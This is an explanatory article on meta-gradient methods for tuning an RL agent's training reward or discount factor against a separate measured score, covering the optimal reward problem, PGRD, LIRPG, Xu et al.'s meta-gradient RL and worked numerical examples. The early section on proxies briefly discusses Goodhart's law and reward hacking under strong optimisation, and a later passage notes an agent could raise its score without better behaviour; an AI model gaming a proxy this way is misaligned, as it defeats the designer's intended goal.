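# Tuning a training reward for performance on a separate objective: meta-gradients through one policy update and the proxy problem

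## The reward an agent trains on and the score it is judged by

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the textbook setting, the agent learns from the same reward that the designer uses to judge it, but the two can be different. A tennis player may spend most of the week hitting a ball against a wall, with no opponent and no points to win, although only matches count at the end of the season. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) used this arrangement as the model for a kind of reinforcement learning that alternates periods of practice, which have no task reward, with matches that supply it. The player needs a goal during practice, perhaps a long unbroken rally or a ball that comes back low and fast, and the best goal is whichever one wins more matches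 later. Since 2018, researchers have had methods that let an agent find such a goal for itself by calculating how a small change in the training reward would change the later score.

### Policy, return and policy gradient

At each step $t$, an agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $i$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Let $G_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards, and $J(\theta)$ the policy's average return over a whole episode.

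To learn is to change $\theta$ so that $J$ rises. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the action just taken. $G_t$ scales that change by the rewards that followed the action. The sum over $t$ adds the contributions of all steps, $\gamma^t$ discounts the later ones, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages over the episodes that the policy produces (in practice, a sample of them). Many papers, including *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018), drop the $\gamma^t$, which gives late steps somewhat more weight. The agent then takes a small step along this gradient,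 $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

Suppose an agent can go only left or right, and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ the two are equally likely. The agent goes right and earns a return of 1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.5, so with a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$ the parameter moves to 0.05 and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to about 0.512. A return of 10 would have moved the parameter ten times as far, and a return of 0 would have left it unchanged.

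The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. A designer can compute $G_t$ from the game's own points or from a different stream of numbers, and the formula will push the policy towards whatever increases $G_t$.

### Signal, score and goal

This freedom makes it necessary to distinguish three things that are commonly called "the reward". The *training signal* is the reward used to update the policy, and it may have its own adjustable parameters, written $\eta$. The *measured score* is the number by which the designer rates the resulting policy, such as matches won, points in a video game, or success rate on a set of test problems. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, which the score only partly captures.

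One example from Rajendran and colleagues is an office robot that practises in the evenings for its daytime work. Its training signal might be a reward for carrying a full cup across an empty room, while its measured score might be the number of errands it finishes during the day. The intended goal is an office whose staff are glad to have the robot around, which depends on many things an errand count doesn't measure, such as whether the robot blocks the corridor.

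The literature has several names for the first two. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the reward that evaluates behaviour from the reward that guides it. The most common pair of names is "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines extrinsic rewards as those that set the task and express the designer's preferences, and intrinsic rewards as those meant to help the agent learn. "Intrinsic" can mislead, since elsewhere the word suggests curiosity or play. A learned intrinsic reward may reward exploration, but only if exploration raises the extrinsic return.

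A proxy is a quantity that someone optimises in place of another that matters more. The training signal is a proxy for the measured score, and the score is in turn a proxy for the intended goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) holds that the specified objective is a proxy for the intended goal in most real applications. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it hard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to strong optimisation, which drives a policy into unfamiliar regions where the features that used to accompany quality no longer do.

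### Why train on anything but the score

Training an agent directly on the score it is judged by is often the right choice, but scores tend to be poor training signals. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the usual problems. Rewards can be sparse, as when a robot arm earns one only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place. They can be delayed, which makes it hard to tell which of many actions earned them. They can also be coarse, with a single value for a long sequence of decisions. When rewards are sparse, the policy-gradient update is zero as long as every return is zero, so an agent that has never succeeded gets no information about how to begin. While an agent is practising, it receives no task reward at all.

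A less obvious reason is that an agent with a short life, a poor memory or a false picture of its surroundings may collect more of the task reward by pursuing something else. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates this with a simulated bird. The bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when standing on the same square. It learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step, but the model rests on the assumption that the bird's current observation is all there is to know. The model therefore predicts worms wherever the bird has found them before, even at the end of a corridor that the bird has just emptied.

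The score was the number of worms eaten. With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in its life. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. Singh and colleagues then considered rewards that combined a term for eating with one for novelty. The novelty term was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The best mixture put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, and with it the bird ate about 409 worms. The bird's model was as wrong as before, but the novelty term kept sending it to corridors it had not visited lately. Potential-based shaping could not have solved the problem, because it adds reward without altering the best policy, and the solution had to change which behaviour the planner ranked highest.

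The agent's limits determine how much a different reward can help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same foraging task for 200,000 steps and added an agent that properly tracked where the worm could still be. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The bird with the novelty reward ate 0.075, about two thirds as many, and the bird with the plain task reward ate almost none. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A different reward helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It did not help at a depth of zero, where the agent acts at random whatever its reward, or at depths of eight or more, where the bird could already plan its way to any worm.

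### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned the observation into a problem with a definite answer. Choose the reward that, when this particular agent learns from it in this environment, produces the highest score:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The agent $A$ includes its learning algorithm and its limitations, and $A(r)$ is that agent with the reward function $r$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates. The environment $M$ is drawn from the range $P$ in which the agent has to do well. Agent and environment together generate a history $h$ of everything that happens in the agent's life, and $F$, which the paper calls fitness, is the measured score of that history. There are two nested searches. Within each life, the agent looks for a good policy under the reward it has, and outside those lives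 the designer looks for a good reward.

$F$ covers the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, so a reward that helps the agent learn quickly can score higher than one that would eventually lead to a better policy. The best reward also depends on both the agent and the environment, so a designer who gives the bird a better memory has to solve the problem again.

Bratman and colleagues point out that, by definition, the optimal reward can never do worse than the task reward as long as the task reward is among the candidates, and that it cannot do better for an agent without limitations. This guarantee ignores the computing time needed to find the optimal reward, which might have helped more if used for extra planning. In their tests on several small domains and the board game Othello, agents that used part of a fixed computing budget to improve their reward outscored agents that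 used all of it to plan with the task reward.

The other restriction is that the optimal reward problem takes the designer's evaluation, $F$, as known, unlike methods that try to infer what people want from their behaviour or their answers to questions. If $F$ differs from the intended goal, a perfect solution still maximises $F$.

### From exhaustive search to gradients

The first solutions came from trying out large numbers of rewards, as in another experiment by Singh and colleagues, which resembles the tennis player's situation. An agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. It has to learn where the boxes are, open one, and eat the food on the next step, before it escapes. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so it cannot score during that time.

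Each reward function consisted of seven numbers, one for each possible combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. The researchers evaluated 54,000 such functions, simulating repeated lifetimes for each one at several settings of the agent's learning rate and exploration rate. In the version where food appeared late, the best function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.05 for most hungry states, and only −0.01 for being hungry with a box half open. This smaller penalty was enough to make the agent run back and forth opening empty boxes, so it knew the route by the time food appeared. Some lower-scoring functions kept both boxes open even longer, but the agent did not stop to eat.

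With seven numbers, 54,000 combinations allow fewer than five values for each number. Twenty numbers at five values each would give nearly a hundred trillion combinations, and a reward computed by a neural network has thousands of parameters or more. This kind of search could show that good rewards exist, but it had no prospect of finding them in a problem of realistic size.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, published a way round this in the same year, under the name Policy Gradient for Reward Design, or PGRD. Their agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, gives each available action a value according to the reward it expects to collect, and then picks actions at random with a strong preference for the highly valued ones. Such a planner is a procedure that converts a reward into behaviour. The parameters $\eta$ of the reward are therefore, indirectly,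 the parameters of a policy, and the policy gradient applies to them. If $U$ is the designer's average score and $\mu$ the agent's action probabilities, the chain rule splits the calculation in two:

$$\nabla_\eta U = \nabla_\mu U\;\nabla_\eta \mu$$

Any policy-gradient method already estimates the factor $\nabla_\mu U$ from experience. The factor $\nabla_\eta \mu$ requires differentiating through the planning, and this derivative has the same recursive form as planning. The derivative of an action's value is the derivative of its immediate reward plus the discounted, averaged derivative of the values one step later. The agent can compute the values and their derivatives in a single pass. With a planning depth of zero, there is no recursion, the agent ranks actions directly by their reward, and PGRD reduces to an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

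This let the agent improve its reward during its single lifetime, without first simulating thousands of others. In the foraging world, with the worm in view, Sorg and colleagues started each agent on the plain task reward and let PGRD adjust it. Agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead collected significantly more worms than identical agents whose reward stayed fixed. At six steps, the planner could already reach every worm, so there was nothing to improve (the two 2010 papers count planning depth slightly differently). In a harder test, agents planned with a false map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the adjusted reward eventually made up for the map's errors entirely, and agents of every planning depth approached the best possible score. PGRD is also proven to converge, though only to a stable point that will typically be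 a local optimum.

PGRD depends on the agent being a planner. A planner's behaviour follows from its current reward parameters $\eta$, so a change in $\eta$ immediately changes the action probabilities, which can be differentiated with respect to $\eta$. A policy-gradient agent's behaviour follows from its policy parameters $\theta$, which earlier updates have built up, so a change in the reward affects what the agent does only after a further update has altered $\theta$. Differentiating the score with respect to the reward therefore requires differentiating through the learning process. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues still described the case of learning agents as an open problem, which they addressed with LIRPG, an algorithm that takes the derivative through a single policy update.

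## Differentiating a score through one policy update

In LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), Zheng and colleagues train a reward function alongside the policy. The function has parameters $\eta$ and gives a reward $r_\eta(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the paper's experiments, the policy and the reward function are both neural networks. The policy learns from the task reward plus the learned reward, while the reward function learns from the task reward alone. After each policy update, the algorithm estimates how a small change in $\eta$ during the update would have affected the updated policy's performance on the task, and it adjusts $\eta$ in the direction that would have improved it.

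### The inner update

Let $r^{ex}_i$ be the task reward at step $i$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the learned reward. The policy learns from the combined return

$$G^{ex+in}_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\big(r^{ex}_i+\lambda\, r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

and the inner update is an ordinary policy-gradient step on that return, estimated from one episode:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\sum_t G^{ex+in}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

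The measured score is $J^{ex}(\theta')$, the average discounted task return of the updated policy. It leaves out the learned reward, so $\eta$ can affect the score only by changing $\theta'$.

LIRPG adds the learned reward to the task reward, so both appear in the inner update. The derivation doesn't require the task reward, so it also applies to an agent that practises without one.

### The chain rule

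The reward parameters determine the updated policy, and the updated policy determines the score. For a single reward parameter $\eta_k$, the chain rule adds up the effects that pass through each policy parameter $\theta'_j$:

$$\frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial \eta_k}=\sum_j \frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial \theta'_j}\,\frac{\partial \theta'_j}{\partial \eta_k}$$

For all reward parameters together, this derivative is the meta-gradient, $\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$. PGRD splits its derivative in a similar way, with a planner in place of the policy update.

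The factor $\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}$ is the ordinary policy gradient, taken at the updated parameters and computed from task rewards only. If the updated policy plays an episode, the estimate is

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\approx\sum_t G^{ex}_t\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $G^{ex}_t$ is the task return from step $t$ onwards.

For the factor $\nabla_\eta\theta'$, we differentiate the inner update with respect to $\eta$. Most of that update is constant. The starting point $\theta$ is given, the episode has already happened, and the task rewards came from the environment. Only the learned rewards depend on $\eta$, which leaves

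$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)$$

The calculation is short because the update is linear in the learned rewards, and doubling them doubles their contribution to $\theta'-\theta$. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is a coefficient of the return, so differentiation leaves it unchanged. The algorithm needs only the first derivative of the reward function, even if that function is a complicated network.

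The corresponding derivative is harder to estimate in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a well-known relative of LIRPG. MAML tunes a policy's starting parameters $\theta$ so that the policy can adapt quickly to a new task. Its update is $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$. Because the gradient depends on $\theta$, the derivative of $\theta'$ with respect to $\theta$ is $I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta J(\theta)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2_\theta J(\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives with respect to the policy parameters. For a policy with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Programs can avoid writing it out, but they still have to estimate its effect from noisy samples.

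*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts both kinds of method into one framework. When the tuned parameters are separate from the policy's, as in LIRPG, the general formula contains Hessians only from the second inner update onwards. Those later updates start from policy parameters that already depend on $\eta$, so the algorithm also has to differentiate the policy gradient with respect to the policy parameters. LIRPG avoids these Hessians by treating $\theta$ as a constant at the start of every round, even though it depends on earlier values of $\eta$. Zheng and colleagues later carried the derivative through several updates.

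Some papers still describe the one-step derivative as second-order, including the survey *Meta-Policy Gradients*. Here "second-order" means that the calculation differentiates the inner objective once with respect to $\theta$, to get the update, and once with respect to $\eta$. It never differentiates the policy twice with respect to $\theta$.

### What raises or lowers a reward

Multiplying the two factors and collecting the terms that belong to each learned reward gives a form that is easier to read:

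$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\alpha\lambda\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i),\qquad c_i=\sum_{t\le i}\gamma^{\,i-t}\;\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The dot product compares the direction in parameter space that reinforces the agent's action at step $t$ with the direction that most improves the score. It is positive when the two roughly agree, in which case reinforcing the action would improve the score, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

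In an episode with only one step, the learned reward for an action therefore rises if reinforcing the action would improve the policy's score, and falls if it would lower the score.

In longer episodes, a reward at step $i$ also reinforces the agent's earlier actions, because it counts towards the return of every earlier step. The coefficient $c_i$ therefore includes the discounted dot products for those actions. Suppose an episode has two steps, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the dot products are 0.2 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Then $c_1$ is 0.2, and $c_2$ is $-0.5+0.9\times0.2=-0.32$. A larger reward at the second step would have reinforced both actions, and the harm from the second would have outweighed the benefit from the first, so the reward at that step falls.

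This form also saves memory. The full matrix $\nabla_\eta\theta'$ has an entry for every pair of a policy parameter and a reward parameter, which is too many to store when both networks are large. Taking the dot products first reduces each step of the episode to a single number, so the program never has to build the matrix.

### An example with three actions

In a simple example, a policy makes one choice among three actions, A, B and C, with measured scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. The policy is a softmax with one parameter per action, the logit $\theta_a$, and it chooses action $a$ with probability $e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. All three logits start at zero, so each action has probability 1/3 and the expected score is $(0+0.6+1)/3\approx0.533$.

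The reward function is a table of three numbers, $\eta_A$, $\eta_B$ and $\eta_C$, which are also all zero. The policy trains only on these rewards, with an inner step size of 1. Every quantity is an exact average over the three actions, so the results don't depend on random sampling.

With exact averages, the inner update changes each logit by $\pi_a(\eta_a-\bar\eta)$, where $\pi_a$ is the action's probability and $\bar\eta$ is the policy's average learned reward. Since all the rewards are zero, the logits don't move. But raising one action's reward by a small amount $\varepsilon$ would have raised its own logit by $2\varepsilon/9$ and lowered each of the other two by $\varepsilon/9$. The entries of the derivative $\nabla_\eta\theta'$ are therefore $2/9$ for an action's own reward and $-1/9$ for each of the other rewards.

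The score's gradient has the same form, with measured scores in place of learned rewards. For each action, it is $\pi_a$ times the difference between that action's score and the average score, 0.533. This gives −0.178 for A, 0.022 for B and 0.156 for C.

The chain rule combines them. For C, it gives

$$\tfrac{2}{9}(0.156)-\tfrac{1}{9}(-0.178)-\tfrac{1}{9}(0.022)\approx0.052$$

and the same sum for A and B gives −0.059 and 0.007. We can check the figure for C directly. If $\eta_C$ had been 0.1 instead of zero, the inner update would have moved the logits to about −0.011, −0.011 and 0.022. C's probability would have been 0.341 and the expected score 0.5385, an increase of 0.0052. The meta-gradient predicts $0.1\times0.052$, which is the same.

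We now take an outer step of size 10 along the meta-gradient, go back to the original policy, and repeat the inner update with the new rewards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gradient of the score at $\theta'$ | −0.178 | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| Meta-gradient | −0.059 | 0.007 | 0.052 |
| Learned reward after the outer step | −0.593 | 0.074 | 0.519 |
| Logit after the new inner update | −0.198 | 0.025 | 0.173 |
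| Probability after the new inner update | 0.270 | 0.338 | 0.392 |

The expected score is now $0.6\times0.338+0.392\approx0.594$, up from 0.533. The policy never trained on the measured scores, which affected it only through the three learned rewards.

B's reward hardly changed because its score of 0.6 was only just above average. As the policy improves, the average rises and B falls below it. If the agent continued from the new policy with the new rewards, the next inner update would raise the expected score to about 0.650, and the meta-gradient for B would then be about −0.012. A learned reward of this kind therefore depends on the current policy and is not a fixed estimate of an action's worth. It can change sign during training even if the measured scores stay the same.

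The example gives no reason to prefer a learned reward. The rewards in the table are the measured scores minus their average, multiplied by 10/9. Training directly on the scores with the same inner step size would have reached 0.588, and the small difference from the learned rewards' result comes entirely from the factor of 10/9. The example has only one decision, and every action gets an immediate score, so a learned reward has no delay or sparsity to overcome.

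The meta-gradient also depends on the policy's starting probabilities. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a general formula for softmax policies that have a separate logit for every action in every state. The formula uses the action's advantage, which is how much its score exceeds the policy's average. With three equally likely actions, it reduces to the advantage divided by 9, as in the example. In general, an action's probability affects the result twice, because the inner update moves the logit of a rare action very little, and moving that logit has little effect on the score. Meta-gradients therefore work well for adjusting the rewards of actions the agent already takes fairly often, but they are slow to promote actions it has barely tried. If the policy in the example had started by choosing A and B 49.5% of the time each and C only 1% of the time, the meta-gradient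 would have been about 0.073 for B and 0.0001 for C, even though C is the best action.

If the agent never earns any task reward, the meta-gradient is zero whatever the learned rewards are, just as an ordinary policy gradient would be. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* lists this as a weakness of LIRPG in environments with extremely sparse rewards. A learned reward can spread out a signal that the agent sometimes receives, but this method can't start learning one until the agent has earned some task reward.

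### Reusing the episode

A real agent doesn't know the scores of actions it hasn't tried, so it has to replace the exact averages with samples. In principle it needs two episodes per round, one with the old policy for the inner update and one with the updated policy for the score.

In the three-action example, suppose the agent picks B in the episode for the inner update and C in the episode for the score. Reinforcing B would move the logits in the direction (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and C's score of 1 gives an estimated score gradient of (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). The dot product is −1/3, so B's reward falls, because reinforcing B would take probability away from C. If the agent had picked B both times, the estimate would have been 0.4. Averaging over all nine equally likely pairs of actions gives exactly the meta-gradient in the table. But the true value for B is 0.007, and the individual estimates are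 around fifty times as large, so the agent needs many samples to get even the sign right.

Because episodes are costly, LIRPG plays only one per round and uses it for both purposes. The difficulty is that the episode came from the old policy, whereas the score's gradient should describe the new one. Zheng and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another:

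$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\approx\sum_t G^{ex}_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The fraction equals $\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)$ multiplied by the ratio $\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. The ratio weights each sample by how likely the new policy is to take that action relative to the old one. In the example, C's probability rose from 0.333 to 0.392, so each old sample of C counts 1.175 times, while each sample of A counts 0.811 times. With these weights, samples from the old policy give an average score of 0.594, which is what the new policy would obtain.

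A complete round of LIRPG goes as follows:

1. The agent plays an episode with the current policy $\pi_\theta$.
2. It updates the policy from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the combined task and learned reward.
3. It estimates the gradient of the task return at $\theta'$ from the same episode, with the importance-sampling correction.
4. It calculates the derivative of $\theta'$ with respect to $\eta$ and multiplies the two.
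5. It moves $\eta$ along the result with a step size $\beta$, and begins the next round with the new $\theta'$ and the new $\eta$.

The meta-gradient shows how the reward should have been different in the update just made. The agent applies this correction to the reward for the next update, rather than going back to $\theta$ and repeating the update as in the worked example. This works if a change to the reward that would have helped the last update also helps the next one, which is plausible as long as each update changes the policy only slightly.

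The importance-sampling correction also relies on small updates. LIRPG's ratio covers one action at a time, but after an update the policy may also reach different states and behave differently in the rest of the episode. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of many actions, and such products have very high variance in long episodes. The single ratio is a reasonable approximation when $\theta'$ is close to $\theta$.

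Reusing the same data creates another problem even if the two policies are identical, because both factors of the meta-gradient then contain the same sampling noise. In the three-action example, the agent can no longer pick B for the inner update and C for the score, since it makes only one choice for both. Averaging over the three possible choices gives a meta-gradient of (0, 0.133, 0.222) instead of (−0.059, 0.007, 0.052). Every action with a positive score now appears to deserve a higher reward. This does little harm here because the exact inner update depends only on the differences between rewards, and the differences between the meta-gradient's components are in the right proportions, though twice as large as they should be. With unequal probabilities, the proportions would also be wrong. Larger batches reduce the error, since only $1/n$ of the pairings in a batch of $n$ independent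 decisions pair a decision with itself.

The formulas above use raw returns for simplicity. Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG with A2C and PPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms that reduce noise by comparing each return with a prediction of it. The agent needs two predictors, one for the combined return that trains the policy and one for the task return that trains the reward function. LIRPG improved performance on most of the tasks they tried.

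### Tuning the discount factor in the same way

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same chain rule at about the same time. They left the rewards as they were and tuned how the agent adds them up. Their $\eta$ consisted of at most two numbers in the main experiments, the discount factor $\gamma$ and a bootstrapping parameter. Bootstrapping means replacing some of the later rewards with the agent's own prediction of them. If $v(s)$ is the predicted return from state $s$ and $b$ is the bootstrapping parameter (the paper's symbol is $\lambda$), the return is

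$$g_t=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-b)\,v(s_{t+1})+b\,g_{t+1}\big]$$

With $b=1$ the agent relies entirely on the rewards it received, and with $b=0$ it relies on its prediction from the next step onwards. Actual rewards are noisy and predictions can be wrong, so the best value of $b$ depends on the problem.

The derivation is almost the same. The policy update depends on $\gamma$ and $b$ only through $g_t$, so its derivative is again the derivative of the return times $\alpha\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. If an episode has rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and there is no bootstrapping, the return from the start is $\gamma^2$ and its derivative is $2\gamma$. A higher discount factor would have reinforced the first action more strongly, and the chain rule shows whether that would have improved the score. Unlike with a table of rewards, the return is not linear in the tuned parameter, but the policy update is still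 linear in the return, so differentiating through one step still needs no policy Hessian.

Xu and colleagues tested such tuning on a chain of ten steps in which odd-numbered states gave a reward of 0.1 and even-numbered states gave noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent had to predict the return and could learn a separate discount factor for each state. It learned high discount factors for the informative states and low ones for the noisy states, which cut off the return where it would mostly have added noise.

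Tuning the discount factor raises a question that LIRPG avoids, namely which discount factor the score should use. If the score used the $\gamma$ that the agent was tuning, the agent could change its score without changing its behaviour: where rewards are positive, a higher $\gamma$ makes every return larger. Xu and colleagues therefore computed the score with a fixed reference value $\gamma'$, which they describe as ideally a good proxy for the agent's true objective. They chose it by training agents with four fixed discount factors on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where 100% is a human player's score, the median result was 144% with a discount factor of 0.99, 212% with 0.995, 209% with 0.998 and 115% with 0.999. (These figures are for games that start from positions taken from human play.)

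Meta-gradients then improved on the best of these. With $\gamma'=0.995$, an agent that tuned its own discount factor reached 268%, and one that also tuned the bootstrapping parameter reached 293%. Tuning the bootstrapping parameter alone made little difference. The gains were large, but they depended on the score, which somebody still has to choose. With $\gamma'=0.99$, the agent that tuned its discount factor reached only 233%.

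When $\gamma$ changes during training, the agent's predictions become inaccurate because they refer to the old return. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the policy and the predictor the current values of $\gamma$ and $b$ as inputs, so that the networks could learn suitable outputs for a range of values. Without those inputs, the agent that tuned its discount factor scored only 183%, which is worse than keeping the discount factor fixed at 0.995.

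They also criticised LIRPG for using the same samples for the update and the score. They thought this could cause trouble in random environments because the noise in the two becomes highly correlated. Their own method updates the policy on one sample of experience and scores it on another, a form of cross-validation. This doesn't have to require extra data, because the two samples can swap roles, so that each is used once for training and once for scoring. *Meta-Policy Gradients* describes another option, in which the episode that scores one update becomes the training data for the next. The extra computation for meta-gradients slowed their agent from 20,000 steps per second to about 13,000.

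Xu and colleagues also derived a way to include the influence of earlier updates, by keeping a running total of past derivatives that fades over time. In the Atari experiments they left out the earlier derivatives, which leaves the one-step derivative that LIRPG uses. The two methods therefore differ mainly in what they tune. Zheng and colleagues point out that a learned reward can vary from state to state and change the reward function directly, whereas the discount factor in the Atari experiments was a single number for the whole game.

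The same derivative has since appeared in the training of language models. *AMFT* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Its inner update reduces a weighted sum of two losses, $(1-\mu)L_{RL}+\mu L_{SFT}$, and the only parameter to tune is the weight $\mu$ on imitation. The measured score $U$ is performance on a validation set, a collection of problems for judging the model. Since the update is linear in $\mu$, the derivative of the score through one step is

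$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial\mu}=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta'}U\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta L_{RL}-\nabla_\theta L_{SFT}\big)$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of a loss, so this expression is positive, and the weight on imitation goes up, when a step of imitation would improve the validation score more than a step of reinforcement learning would. *AMFT* relies on a small step size and a smoothly changing loss to make one update representative of the ones that follow. Its meta-gradient can still be noisy, and the method adds a simpler rule that adjusts $\mu$ according to how spread out the model's output probabilities are. Removing that rule reduced performance significantly.

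## Learning a bonus reward alongside the task reward

LIRPG adds its learned reward to the task reward as a bonus, so the basic test is whether an agent with the bonus outscores an otherwise identical agent without it. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues ran this test on Atari games and simulated robots.

### Fifteen Atari games

The baseline was OpenAI's open-source implementation of A2C with its default settings. The LIRPG agent used the same code and settings, plus a second neural network for the learned reward. This network took the same four screen images as the policy and output a reward between −1 and 1 for each available action. The agent multiplied that reward by a weight $\lambda$ of at most 0.05 and added it to the task reward.

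The task reward was the change in the game score, clipped to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 10 points counted the same as one worth 1,000 when the algorithm tuned the learned reward. But Zheng and colleagues compared the agents by their game scores, so even here the algorithm tuned the learned reward using a proxy for the measure of performance.

The experiments used games on which A2C was known to do well, but not to learn so fast that it left little room for improvement. Each agent trained five times on each game, for 50 million steps each time. The LIRPG agent did better on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine of them, on a scale normalised by human scores.

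The comparison has a serious weakness because LIRPG was tuned for each game, while the A2C baseline had a single setting. Zheng and colleagues searched over two of the parameters that LIRPG adds to A2C, trying six values of one and four of the other, and plotted the best of the 24 results for each game. Some of the improvement may therefore be luck, since the best of many noisy results tends to look good even if the bonus does nothing. The experiment shows that for each game at least one LIRPG setting beat default A2C, but not how much a designer would gain by picking one setting in advance.

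A second baseline received a "live bonus", a constant positive reward for every step it survived. This baseline is strong in shooting games, where an agent that lives longer has more chances to score. LIRPG did better on 13 of the 15 games, all but Space Invaders and Asterix. The tuning was again unequal, because the researchers chose the size of the live bonus using two games and applied it to all 15.

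They also checked whether the learned reward was just a fixed preference for certain actions. They took the policy and reward function from a good run of each game, switched off learning and recorded 100,000 steps of play. The learned reward for most actions varied considerably during play, so it depended on what was on the screen.

### Robots with delayed rewards

The other experiments used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In each, the agent has to learn to move a jointed body forward. Zheng and colleagues made the tasks harder by withholding the task reward for 20 steps and then giving the agent the total. They also tried delays of 10 and 40 steps. The learned reward was still available at every step. The baseline here was PPO, and each agent trained for a million steps with each of ten random seeds.

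LIRPG significantly improved PPO's performance on four of the five tasks and reduced it on Ant. It also beat the live bonus on four tasks and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah. These results are better evidence than the Atari result because LIRPG used the same settings on every task, while the live bonus was set to the best of four sizes for each task.

In another run, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, and the task reward was used only to train the reward function. Compared with training on both rewards, performance was similar on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus could not have replaced the task reward, because it does not encourage the body to move forward. The learned reward evidently captured enough of the task for a policy to learn from it. The agent still depended on the task reward, which corrected the reward function after every policy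 update.

### A reward learned over many lifetimes

LIRPG fits its reward to one policy as it trains on one task, so the learned reward might be of little use to a new agent starting from scratch. LIRPG also evaluates the reward by the return within an episode, which gives no credit for a poor episode from which the agent learns something useful for later ones. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues addressed both problems by training a reward function across many agent lifetimes.

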